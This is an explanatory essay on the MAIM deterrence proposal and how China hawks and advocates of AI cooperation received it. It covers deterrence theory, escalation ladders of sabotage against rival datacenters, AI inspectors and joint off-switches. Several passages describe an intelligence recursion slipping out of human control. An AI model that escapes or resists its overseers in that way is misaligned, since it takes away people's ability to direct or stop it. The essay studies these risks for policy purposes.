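# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the Divide between China Hawks and Advocates of Cooperation

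## What divided the two camps, and the deterrence theory both draw on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which rival powers would sabotage any AI project a state undertakes to dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents it as a middle course between racing for dominance and relying on a voluntary halt.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Their proposal entered a debate among people who already took superintelligence seriously, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of them agreed that the outcome would depend heavily on what the United States and China did, but they gave opposite advice. China hawks held that the United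 States must stay ahead of China and that nobody can trust Beijing to keep an agreement. Advocates of cooperation held that the main danger is the race itself, and that the two governments should agree on limits, or even a halt, that each side can verify. These labels simplify a range of views, but two texts show the positions clearly.

### The hawks' text: a Manhattan Project for AI

By November 2024, the hawks' position had appeared in an official document, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The first of its ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan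 Project was the wartime American effort that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. They wanted the government to give multiyear contracts to the leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies. They also wanted the goods the project would need to have a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's top priority label for industrial orders.

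The commissioners based their case for racing on the claim that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor. They called the United States and China "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies. In AI, however, they found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models, while China was advancing fast and finding some ways around export controls. The crash program was therefore a plan to protect an existing US lead.

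The other half of the commissioners' case is distrust of China, which they accused of "blatant disregard" for international agreements. In late 2023 the two governments had agreed to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI, and the commissioners complained that China had kept working against American policy without changing its own behavior. They also thought Xi Jinping had gathered so much authority that hardly anyone could now talk him out of a step that risked catastrophic conflict. Anyone who accepts these claims will expect an AI treaty to constrain only the United States.

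The recommendation is better evidence of what hawks wanted than of whether it would work. It takes up a few lines in a report mostly about trade, Taiwan and military affairs. The commissioners asked for "pace and scale" and attached no safety condition, such as requiring the program to show that it could control what it built.

### The cooperators' text: a moratorium with airstrikes behind it

The starkest statement on the other side was a March 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years. He was responding to an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky respected the signatories but did not sign, because he thought they were asking for far too little.

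He argued that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human system care about people. A system that does not care would use people, and whatever they need to live, for its own ends, and would be too capable for them to stop. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but with such a system the first serious failure would kill everyone. He concluded that if someone builds one under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Many people who worry about AI put the odds far lower, and much of the rest of his article depends on his higher estimate.

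Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every graphics processor sold. Unlike the American commissioners, who saw the technology as a prize, he thought it "can have no true owner". He wanted Washington to show China by its actions that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

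The article became notorious for Yudkowsky's statement that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of processors, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should run some risk of nuclear exchange to do it. In notes added over the next two days, he explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the other country, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He told critics who read the article as a call for violence that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from violence. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He granted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, which would make a strike on an outsider extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt any of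 his proposals.

Yudkowsky also insisted that governments say openly, well in advance, what would lead them to use force, so that no rival builds a datacenter expecting them to back down. The best-known plea for a moratorium thus includes a piece of deterrence theory. His own institute, MIRI, later drew the connection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which begins with the airstrike proposal and then turns to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Yudkowsky's position was extreme within his camp, and many who wanted a pause did not want threats of force. Still, willingness to threaten force did not separate hawks from cooperators, because Yudkowsky wanted a coalition strong enough to forbid the race, while the hawks wanted the strength to win it.

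### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means persuading them not to do something by making it look too harmful to them or too likely to fail. Strategists worked out most of the theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind, and the Cold War in Europe is still the easiest example to reason from. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita lists the problems NATO faced there, including how to deter a Soviet invasion and how to make the American threat of punishment more credible.

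A deterring state first needs a red line, the act or threshold that it says will trigger its response. For NATO the obvious one was Soviet divisions crossing into West Germany. It was a good red line because everyone understood it and no army could cross it unnoticed. Smaller moves were harder to handle. If Soviet troops had closed a road to West Berlin for an afternoon, few people would have called it an invasion, and a patient adversary might have made many such moves.

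The threat behind the line has to be credible, which requires both capability, the technical means to carry it out, and will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences for oneself. The United States clearly had the capability, but its will was in doubt, because an American president who launched nuclear weapons to save Hamburg might lose Chicago, and both the Soviets and the Europeans could see that.

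Then the cost has to outweigh the gain in the eyes of the state that NATO wants to stop. The encyclopedia entry *Deterrence theory* has the usual inequality. Deterrence should hold when

*p* × *C* > *q* × *B*

where *p* is the probability that the deterring state carries out its threat, *C* the cost to the attacker if it does, *q* the probability that the attack succeeds and *B* the benefit of success. All four are the attacker's own estimates, which need not be accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow valued the conquest of Western Europe at 100 and gave an invasion a 60 percent chance, so that the right-hand side came to 60. If it put the cost of American nuclear retaliation at 1,000 and the probability at 10 percent, the left-hand side came to 100, and it stayed at home. Had it lowered that probability to 5 percent, the left-hand side would have dropped to 50 and the invasion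 would have looked worthwhile. Nothing about the weapons would have changed, only Moscow's opinion of the president.

The same inequality shows two ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment raises the left-hand side by threatening costs beyond the failure of the attack. NATO might lose West Germany, but Soviet cities would be destroyed. Deterrence by denial lowers *q* by making the attack likely to fail. If more tanks and troops in West Germany had cut the odds of a successful invasion from 60 to 30 percent, even the weak 5 percent threat would have been enough, since 50 exceeds 30. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial, where it is credible, more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But when the prize is enormous, a modest cut in the odds of success does not deter an attacker.

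One thing the inequality omits is how the attacker expects to fare if it does nothing. A Soviet leadership content with its half of Europe was fairly easy to deter. One that expected to lose that half anyway might have gambled on an invasion with poor odds. (MIRI's researchers later turned these elements into a checklist of seven conditions and applied it to MAIM.)

### Mutual assured destruction and the secure second strike

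Once the Soviet Union could also destroy the United States, each side deterred the other. In the resulting stand-off, called mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. *The Anatomy of Deterrence*, a 1959 article in *World Politics*, states the underlying premise that no gain from a total war could justify its cost, even when there is only a large chance of ruin, not a certainty. For example, conquering Western Europe would have been worth little to the Soviet government if it stood a good chance of losing Moscow as a result.

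The word "still" in that definition matters because the number of bombs a country has in peacetime is a poor guide to how many would survive a surprise attack. In the late 1950s some Americans argued for "minimum deterrence", a view that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) reported with some scorn. They held that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets had 5,000. But suppose the 500 sat on thirty airfields and Soviet missiles could hit all thirty at once. In a crisis Moscow would have had a strong reason to fire first, since it might disarm its enemy, and Washington, knowing this, would have had a reason to fire before Moscow did. Each side's fear would have increased the other's, even if neither wanted a war.

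A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after absorbing an attack, removes that temptation. Submarines that an enemy cannot find provide it, as do mobile launchers and hardened silos. When both sides have such forces, neither gains much by going first, and both can wait to see whether a radar blip is really a missile. However, both populations remain exposed to attack.

The years before a rival has such a force are the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. In both cases the aim was to act before the rival acquired that force.

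### Why a hawk and a cooperator can both fear a sprint

Advanced AI could reopen that window. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that reveals the position of every submarine, tracks every mobile launcher, or makes missile defense work. A state with such tools could attack without fear of retaliation; in the inequality above, *C* falls toward zero. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. They call the greater advantage a strategic monopoly, meaning one state's complete and lasting dominance over its rivals. Superintelligence might create one by speeding up all military research at once, so that its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. None of these tools existed when they wrote, and submarines may stay hard to find even with advanced AI, but a government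 could fear a rival's gaining such tools without being sure that it would.

The other fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they have built. It could happen gradually, as economies and armies grow dependent on automation, or because one person deliberately releases a dangerous system. The route that matters most for a race is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine copying an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace 10,000 times. If the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They judge that a recursion run at full speed would probably escape control. They argue that present safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, but they do not measure the risk.

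A sprint is an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence before anyone else, most likely through recursive self-improvement. Hawks have two reasons to fear a Chinese sprint. If it works, China gains a monopoly on superintelligence, and if it goes wrong, an uncontrolled system endangers the United States too. Advocates of cooperation fear loss of control whichever country causes it. The camps disagree about an American sprint, which the Commission recommended and Yudkowsky thought would kill everyone in both countries.

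The risk a government should accept to win depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. If a controlled victory is worth 1, loss of control 0 and life under a rival's monopoly *L*, and a country that holds back is sure to lose, then it should sprint whenever the probability of losing control is below 1 − *L*. An official who scores defeat at 0.7 would accept a risk of nearly 30 percent. One who believes "Better dead than Red", a Cold War slogan that Hendrycks and colleagues quote, scores defeat at zero or less and would accept almost any risk. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

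The official's calculation is weakest in assuming that holding back means losing. If the rival would hold back too, and that outcome scores 0.95, the tolerable risk drops below 5 percent. Much of the disagreement between hawks and advocates of cooperation is therefore about what China would do if the United States stopped. Advocates of cooperation hope a verifiable treaty would ensure that China stopped too, while hawks doubt that any treaty could. A threat to wreck the rival's project might achieve this without requiring either government to trust the other.

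## The authors' case for mutual sabotage threats as a middle course

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a strategy around such a threat and published it in March 2025. Hendrycks explained the timing later that month in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that AI was improving quickly at software engineering and other reasoning-heavy work, and that China had closed much of the gap with the United States. He thought officials might soon ask what to do about superintelligence, and he wanted to have a better answer ready than a race.

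### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for deterrence by ruling out three other strategies. One is a hands-off strategy, whose supporters want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They oppose even a duty to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because they fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win. They also oppose export controls, which they think concentrate power, and would sell AI chips to any customer, including American adversaries. They want American companies to keep publishing model weights, the learned numbers that anyone can use to run a model, because they believe AI strengthens defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this strategy neither credible nor coherent. Selling chips to China does seem inconsistent with worrying that it will win. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues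 that attackers, not defenders, have the advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because they do not expect governments to keep it. Its supporters assume that every major power will pause when tests show an AI crossing a danger threshold, such as hacking well or operating on its own, but armed forces want an AI that hacks well. A treaty would not help while nobody can verify compliance, because each government would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will break any such treaty unless it is backed by a threat of force. This argument does not count against Yudkowsky's proposal, since he also wanted force. On enforcement, they are closer to him than to the many supporters of a pause who wanted no threats.

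Their longest objection is to the monopoly strategy, in which one project secures sole control of advanced AI, as in the Manhattan Project the Commission proposed. They picture a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, a large fraction of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find the compound and missiles could reach it, and Hendrycks added in the interview that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. A Chinese government that watched the compound being built could wait for the United States to give it orders, wait for an American accident, or act first, and they think it would act first. The desert compound is their own detail, since the commissioners had asked for contracts with existing companies, but the objection still applies because the largest datacenters are easy to see anywhere.

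The authors lay out the possible outcomes in a decision tree. China may sabotage the American project, which starts an escalating conflict. If China holds off, it may overtake the United States and then either crush its rival with a superweapon or lose control of its own AI, which kills everyone. If the United States stays ahead, it may lose control of its AI, which also kills everyone. Or it may keep control but find that it has no superweapon, in which case Beijing treats the attempt as a grave provocation even though the balance of power has hardly moved. An American victory requires that China hold off and that the United States win the race, keep control and gain a superweapon. The authors call extreme escalation the typical outcome.

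The tree has no probabilities, so it shows how the project could go wrong but not how likely each failure is. An official who thought China was far behind and that controlling AI was an ordinary engineering problem could accept every branch and still want the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a milder form of monopoly, an international consortium to lead AI development. They compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They give it little space because it had attracted less interest from policymakers.

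### Why they expect rivals to act

Hawks fear that a Chinese sprint to superintelligence would give China a monopoly if it worked and produce an uncontrolled system if it went wrong. Any state that builds superintelligence poses the same two dangers to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) therefore concludes that those rivals would probably threaten to sabotage the project, or actually do it.

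This reasoning helps the authors' case because it does not require governments to agree about AI risk. A general who believes that AI will always obey its owner and a scientist who believes that it never will both have a reason to stop a rival's project. The weak point is the assumption that the project would produce something so powerful. If it might produce only a better office assistant, sabotage could start a needless conflict. Hendrycks answered in the interview that a government could relax only by betting that extra intelligence would yield no destabilizing breakthroughs, and he did not think officials would take that bet.

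Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his center, argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even American allies, they added, would have reason to worry about an accident.

Hendrycks and Schmidt made the same point to American readers by reversing the roles. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), they imagine Beijing pulling ahead and nearing a self-improving superintelligence. Washington might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. Readers who accept this should expect the same from Xi Jinping if the United States comes close to such a system, or from Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of building one first.

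In March 2025 all of this was a forecast. Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and did not claim that China already thought this way. He expected governments to change their minds as more officials adopted the view of what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, that AI is very powerful and could automate a great deal of work within the decade. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spy agencies and cyber commands do not need persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job. They also expect norms to change, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

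### The project they most want to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues see an intelligence recursion as the clearest case for sabotage, and do not propose sabotaging AI research in general. An intelligence recursion does not include today's use of AI to assist human researchers.

In the authors' illustration, 10,000 copies, each working at 100 times human pace, would do a million researcher-years of work every year, yet they assume only a tenfold speed-up. That assumption could hold even if most of the work were wasted, for instance because the copies had to wait for chips to run their experiments. In the interview, Hendrycks used 100,000 copies and compared them with the 200 or so researchers he thought OpenAI had.

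The tenfold figure is a supposition, but it explains why a small lead could matter so much. If China is six months behind when an American company starts a recursion, then by the time China reaches the company's starting point, the company will have had six months at ten times the usual pace and will be five years ahead. In ordinary times, a country that is six months behind can hope to catch up. A five-year lead might be long enough for the leader to build the weapons its rival fears.

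Hendrycks and Khoja cite company leaders as evidence that AI developers really plan to use AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has written that AI's ability to help make smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed doing ten years of research in one year or even one month. Both men have a commercial interest in making such claims, but Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

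### Why they think sabotage would work

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can carry it out. The authors argue that they can, partly because AI companies were easy to spy on in 2025. Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" and said that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program that many companies use, could let a foreign intelligence service see almost everything. He also said that more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American companies were Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through relatives in China. He added that he was not calling them spies.

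The other part of the case is that AI data centers are hard to protect. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings that give off enormous heat. Nobody can currently defend such a building from hypersonic missiles if it is above ground. A government could bury it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding the site to hold ten times as many chips would be close to impossible. A rival would also have years to sabotage the construction, and could always threaten something else the builder valued.

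The authors compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards, so Stuxnet is a precedent only for delay, but delay is much of what they want. They hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, prevents many of the ways people could lose control of AI, and makes a bid for monopoly look futile.

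A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before it is finished has less reason to start it. In the inequality from Cold War theory, sabotage works mostly by lowering *q*, the chance of success, which makes MAIM closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that, despite the similar names, MAIM rests on preemption, as with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, while MAD rests on retaliation after an attack. They therefore hold that MAIM does not need a secure second strike and can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project.

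A diagram in the March paper compares the nuclear and AI stand-offs. It labels a nuclear first strike by either side unstable and MAD stable. Likewise, it labels a bid for AI dominance by either country unstable and MAIM stable. It labels mutual disarmament unstable in both cases. The authors thus see the same instability in the hawks' goal of an unchallengeable American lead and in the kind of halt many cooperators want. The diagram gives only labels, so the support for this conclusion has to come from the measures the authors propose.

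### A ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an AI project, which they call maiming attacks, into an escalation ladder. The ladder starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or spoiling a training run, followed by overt cyberattacks on a datacenter or the power plant that supplies it. Physical attacks on the same targets come next. The highest step is broader hostilities, with attacks on many datacenters or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

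The escalation ladder gives a government options between ignoring a dangerous project and starting a war. It can answer an early move with a small step and keep harsher ones in reserve. The authors want states to build up their cyberattack capabilities so that leaders have choices other than a missile strike or inaction. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks said in the interview that disabling a nearby power plant would be enough.

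Covert sabotage also appeals to them because it may avoid a public quarrel between the two governments. Training runs are unpredictable and often disappoint without interference, so the victim may blame bad luck. But a government that blames bad luck has received no warning, so the threat has to be public even when the attacks are secret. Several of the stabilizing measures are meant to make it public.

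### How they would keep the stand-off calm

The authors hold that MAIM is already the default and requires no long treaty negotiations, so long as states recognize the position they are in. They also hold that states should maintain it deliberately. They see no contradiction, because MAD also arose as a by-product of building bombs, and the superpowers later worked to keep it stable.

The authors want each side to know the other's escalation ladder and to know that the other understands its own. Otherwise a government might mistake a cyberattack on one datacenter for the start of a war. They also want states to stop the smuggling of AI chips, partly because a clear ladder would not deter an extremist group that does not mind losing.

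The authors would then have states agree not to fortify their datacenters. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles because a working shield would have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate. Similarly, a government whose datacenter nobody could damage could race without fear of sabotage. The authors worry that even a rumor of such a site could cause alarm.

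This reasoning is awkward when applied to computer security. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was not asking AI companies to protect themselves against a superpower's spies, because the effort would take many years, drive away much of their staff and make the stand-off less stable. Yet the same strategy requires companies to safeguard model weights "like classified intelligence", in the words of the Center for AI Safety, so that they do not leak to terrorists. The two positions are compatible only if the companies' defenses keep out criminals but not a great power's intelligence services. American companies may have been in roughly that position in 2025, but it would be a strange goal, and a company that took the threat of theft seriously would probably build stronger defenses than that.

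The authors propose a simpler measure, building the largest datacenters far from large cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos in the nuclear era, so that an attack on an AI project would kill as few people as possible. Hendrycks pointed out that if a datacenter shares its power plant with a city, disabling the plant also cuts off the city's power.

The attacker also needs to know which datacenters matter, because most run ordinary services for consumers. Espionage can help, but the authors expect the threat of sabotage to also give states the leverage to demand inspections, and a government with nothing to hide would gain by agreeing. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. Unlike missiles, however, the work done by computers inside a building does not show up in aerial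 photographs.

The authors suggest using AI inspectors, which would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the facility was creating a new destabilizing model. Human inspectors would be a worse choice because they would learn trade secrets or classified information and might take it home. The authors call AI inspection speculative but increasingly plausible, and six months later Hendrycks and Khoja judged new research on verification early but promising. The host government would have to trust the system not to leak secrets, and the visiting government would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it. Working AI inspectors would also help if developers came to need fewer chips and could spread them over many sites, which would make projects much harder to find from the air.

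Finally, the authors mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together shut down a project. They say little about how such a switch would work, but it completes their account of how the stand-off could mature. They sort the tools by purpose and by whether one state uses them alone.

| Purpose | One state acting alone | Several states acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a project | Espionage | Verification |
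| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Most of the tools in the left-hand column existed in 2025, but those in the right-hand column depended on agreements nobody had negotiated and partly on technology nobody had built. The two treaties show that rivals can agree to remain exposed to each other, but the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies a year later.

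### What the proposal offers hawks

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness, and the last two include much of what hawks already wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask the United States to stop competing with China. Hendrycks expected rivalry to continue at full speed in AI chips, drones and robotics, and compared this with the Cold War, when the superpowers kept competing after both had given up on a nuclear monopoly.

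In TIME he and Schmidt described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and to restrain rivals. They called for more cyberattack capability, more surveillance of adversaries' AI programs, stronger export controls on chips, and a clear American warning that a rival's bid for superintelligence would provoke retaliation. The essay does not mention inspections, AI verifiers or joint off-switches. A hawk who read only that version could easily miss that the United States would also have to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

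Hendrycks and colleagues argue for export controls by comparing AI chips to enriched uranium. They report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. The chips come from few companies and, according to Hendrycks, cost more than $30,000 each, so a government could plausibly keep track of them. Chip controls are not enough, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose protecting model weights and building safeguards into the models that the public uses.

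The March paper states that these controls are aimed at rogue actors, such as terrorists, whom no threat of sabotage would deter. Hawks care at least as much about denying chips to China. The paper's comparison of chips with uranium supports tracking every chip but does not settle how many China should be able to buy, so hawks and cooperators could read the same recommendation differently.

The argument for domestic manufacturing centers on China. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the two countries were roughly level in models and data, that China could build power plants faster, and that America's main advantage was in chips. Western allies added more than 90 percent of the value in making them, but the last stage was in Taiwan. He cited forecasts that put the chance of China invading Taiwan this decade at 20 percent or more. An invasion would end the American advantage, so he wanted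 AI chip factories in the United States or in safer allied countries. He noted that China was spending about $50 billion a year on its own chip industry, roughly what the United States had set aside in total under the CHIPS Act. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the version on the forum LessWrong, also includes adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully using AI in military command.

In return, hawks would give up the sprint. They would also accept that China could wreck an American project, and would have to leave China able to do so.

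### What the proposal offers advocates of cooperation

If the threat works, advocates of cooperation would get some years in which nobody starts a recursion, which is the way of losing control that worries them most. They would also get the beginnings of the inspection system that a treaty would require.

Hendrycks shares their fear. When Frazier asked whether he was sleeping better or worse, he put the chance of a catastrophe or other extremely bad outcome at about 50 percent, down from the 80 percent he would have given some years before, and said that there was at least more of a strategy now. He had little faith in persuading companies. He thought competitive pressure determined almost everything they did and their published safety research made little difference. He advised people who wanted to reduce the risk to pressure governments instead.

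Hendrycks also saw room for the United States and China to work together against third parties, since neither would gain if terrorists learned to make bioweapons with AI. Frazier asked whether China might let some capabilities reach militants to draw the United States into a war in the Middle East. Hendrycks thought that would be imprudent, because dangerous skills tend to come together in the same models and China could not easily pass on only the ones it chose.

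Cooperators would also have to make large concessions. AI development, including military development, would continue until just short of recursion. Governments would spend heavily on ways to attack one another's computers. Until inspections began, the threat of sabotage would be the only check on a dangerous project.

### From threats to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja went furthest toward the advocates of cooperation in September 2025, when they called deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states have no strong reason to accept inspection while they feel safe without it. The danger of sabotage would give them one, since a government that lets inspectors in can show that its datacenters are harmless. Once inspection exists, states can make agreements they could not have enforced before, including limits stricter than a ban on recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja also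 argue that wary rivals would probably refuse a halt unless they could both detect a violation and stop it, and that MAIM lets them do both. A reluctant state might give in to pressure to cooperate.

A government that fears sabotage can also respond by hiding and protecting its projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would cost too much and confirm the rival's worst suspicions, so they expect most states to choose openness. The path from threats to agreement depends on this judgment about how frightened governments behave, and the nuclear case only partly supports it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but the ABM Treaty came 23 years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the Soviet Union and the United States close to war. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only "for some years" until something more verifiable replaces it.

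The March paper ends by describing how the stand-off could be resolved. Its authors do not want a permanent ban. They expect AI short of superintelligence to spread through the economy and make countries richer, and they hope that leaders with more to lose would then find détente attractive. During détente, several states could carry out an intelligence recursion together, slowly, under multilateral supervision and with a low tolerance for risk, after negotiating how to share the benefits. Hendrycks said much the same in the interview, and said it would come "much later on".

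The joint project is much like the international consortium that the authors passed over at the start because policymakers were less interested in it. They seem to expect a period of mutual danger to create that interest. The participating states would also have to agree on how much risk counts as low, and some of them would have spent the previous years preparing to sabotage one another.

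## How China hawks received the proposal

China hawks had a reason to take the paper seriously even before reading it, because two of its three authors had spent years telling Washington to beat China at AI.

### What Schmidt and Wang had said before

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its proposals included a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024, TIME reported that he wanted an "Apollo program for the age of AI" to win the technology race with China. He also worried about control. In an interview before the paper, he said that the United States must win but that people should unplug AI systems once they reach a certain capability, according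 to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

Wang's record was more one-sided. On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war", as Albergotti reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025). In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he proposed that the government spend more on computing power and data, train workers, make every federal agency ready for AI by 2027, produce more energy, and test leading models without stifling innovation. He complained that the government put about 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms and neglected the rest. Scale AI sells data, so it stood to gain from more federal spending on data.

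About six weeks later he co-authored a paper that argued against bidding for a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper does not conflict with any of his five steps, none of which mentions superintelligence. He and Schmidt gave up the idea that the United States should use its lead to build superintelligence alone. That was a real concession from people who had talked about winning, because a stand-off that both sides work to preserve has no winner. But they did not have to give up any of the policies they had been asking for.

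Neither man changed his vocabulary afterwards. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), his April testimony to a House committee, Wang described what the country must do "to stay ahead of China". In May he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that people in his Washington meetings kept comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, and that he could always tell them he grew up in Los Alamos, according to the CSIS transcript, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

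Perhaps both men meant winning in trade, weapons and everyday use of AI, but not in superintelligence. This reading fits Wang better than Schmidt. Schmidt's later essay, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, describes several overlapping contests. The first is with China, and there he notes that American laboratories lead the push toward AGI. It is hard to see how anyone could win that contest without coming close to the sprint that, according to the paper, states should avoid.

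### Supporters and their reasons

Distrust of Beijing gives hawks a good argument for MAIM. A treaty against superintelligence is worth little if Beijing breaks its agreements, but the ability to wreck a Chinese training run would still be useful. The argument grows stronger as the American lead shrinks, because a country that cannot count on building superintelligence first gains a lot from making sure that nobody builds it. Wang told Trump that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues much the same reason for thinking that a plan to race ahead had become fragile.

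Hendrycks also warned about the alternative many hawks preferred, cutting off China's supply of chips. "You might incentivize the Taiwan invasion eventually," he said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. He reasoned that a China without chips might attack Taiwan, which makes them, so that the United States would lose its advantage too.

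Most of the open praise came from people connected to the authors. Varun Krovi runs the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organization of Hendrycks's center. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, he called the recommendations "the boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet" and urged policymakers to adopt them "to ensure U.S. leadership". The statement does not mention that American datacenters would have to stay open to attack. It shows how the authors' allies wanted to present the paper to hawks, but not whether hawks accepted it.

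Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the national security establishment had received the paper well, at least "among people who are interested in AI stuff". He had spent the previous week in Washington, partly in the Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work, but his visit does not show that officials endorsed the proposal. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, wrote that the establishment "seems to be listening", but Hendrycks was the only person it interviewed about this.

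The clearest independent supporter on the right was Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur. In *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, published in the Washington Examiner in March 2025, he urged policymakers to consider MAIM seriously as a "cornerstone for future international agreements". He accepted even the parts a hawk would like least, such as opening datacenters to scrutiny. But he also shared two of the main hawkish objections, writing that the United States "can and should lead" and that he had never fully believed in the nuclear analogy.

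No prominent hawk in Congress or the administration appears to have endorsed MAIM by name. Around the time the paper came out, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race under Trump (Fortune, 2025).

### A veto for Beijing

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a state can expect to lose its AI project if *any* rival believes the risk is unacceptable (emphasis in original). A hawk would take this to mean that Beijing and Moscow each decide how far American AI may go.

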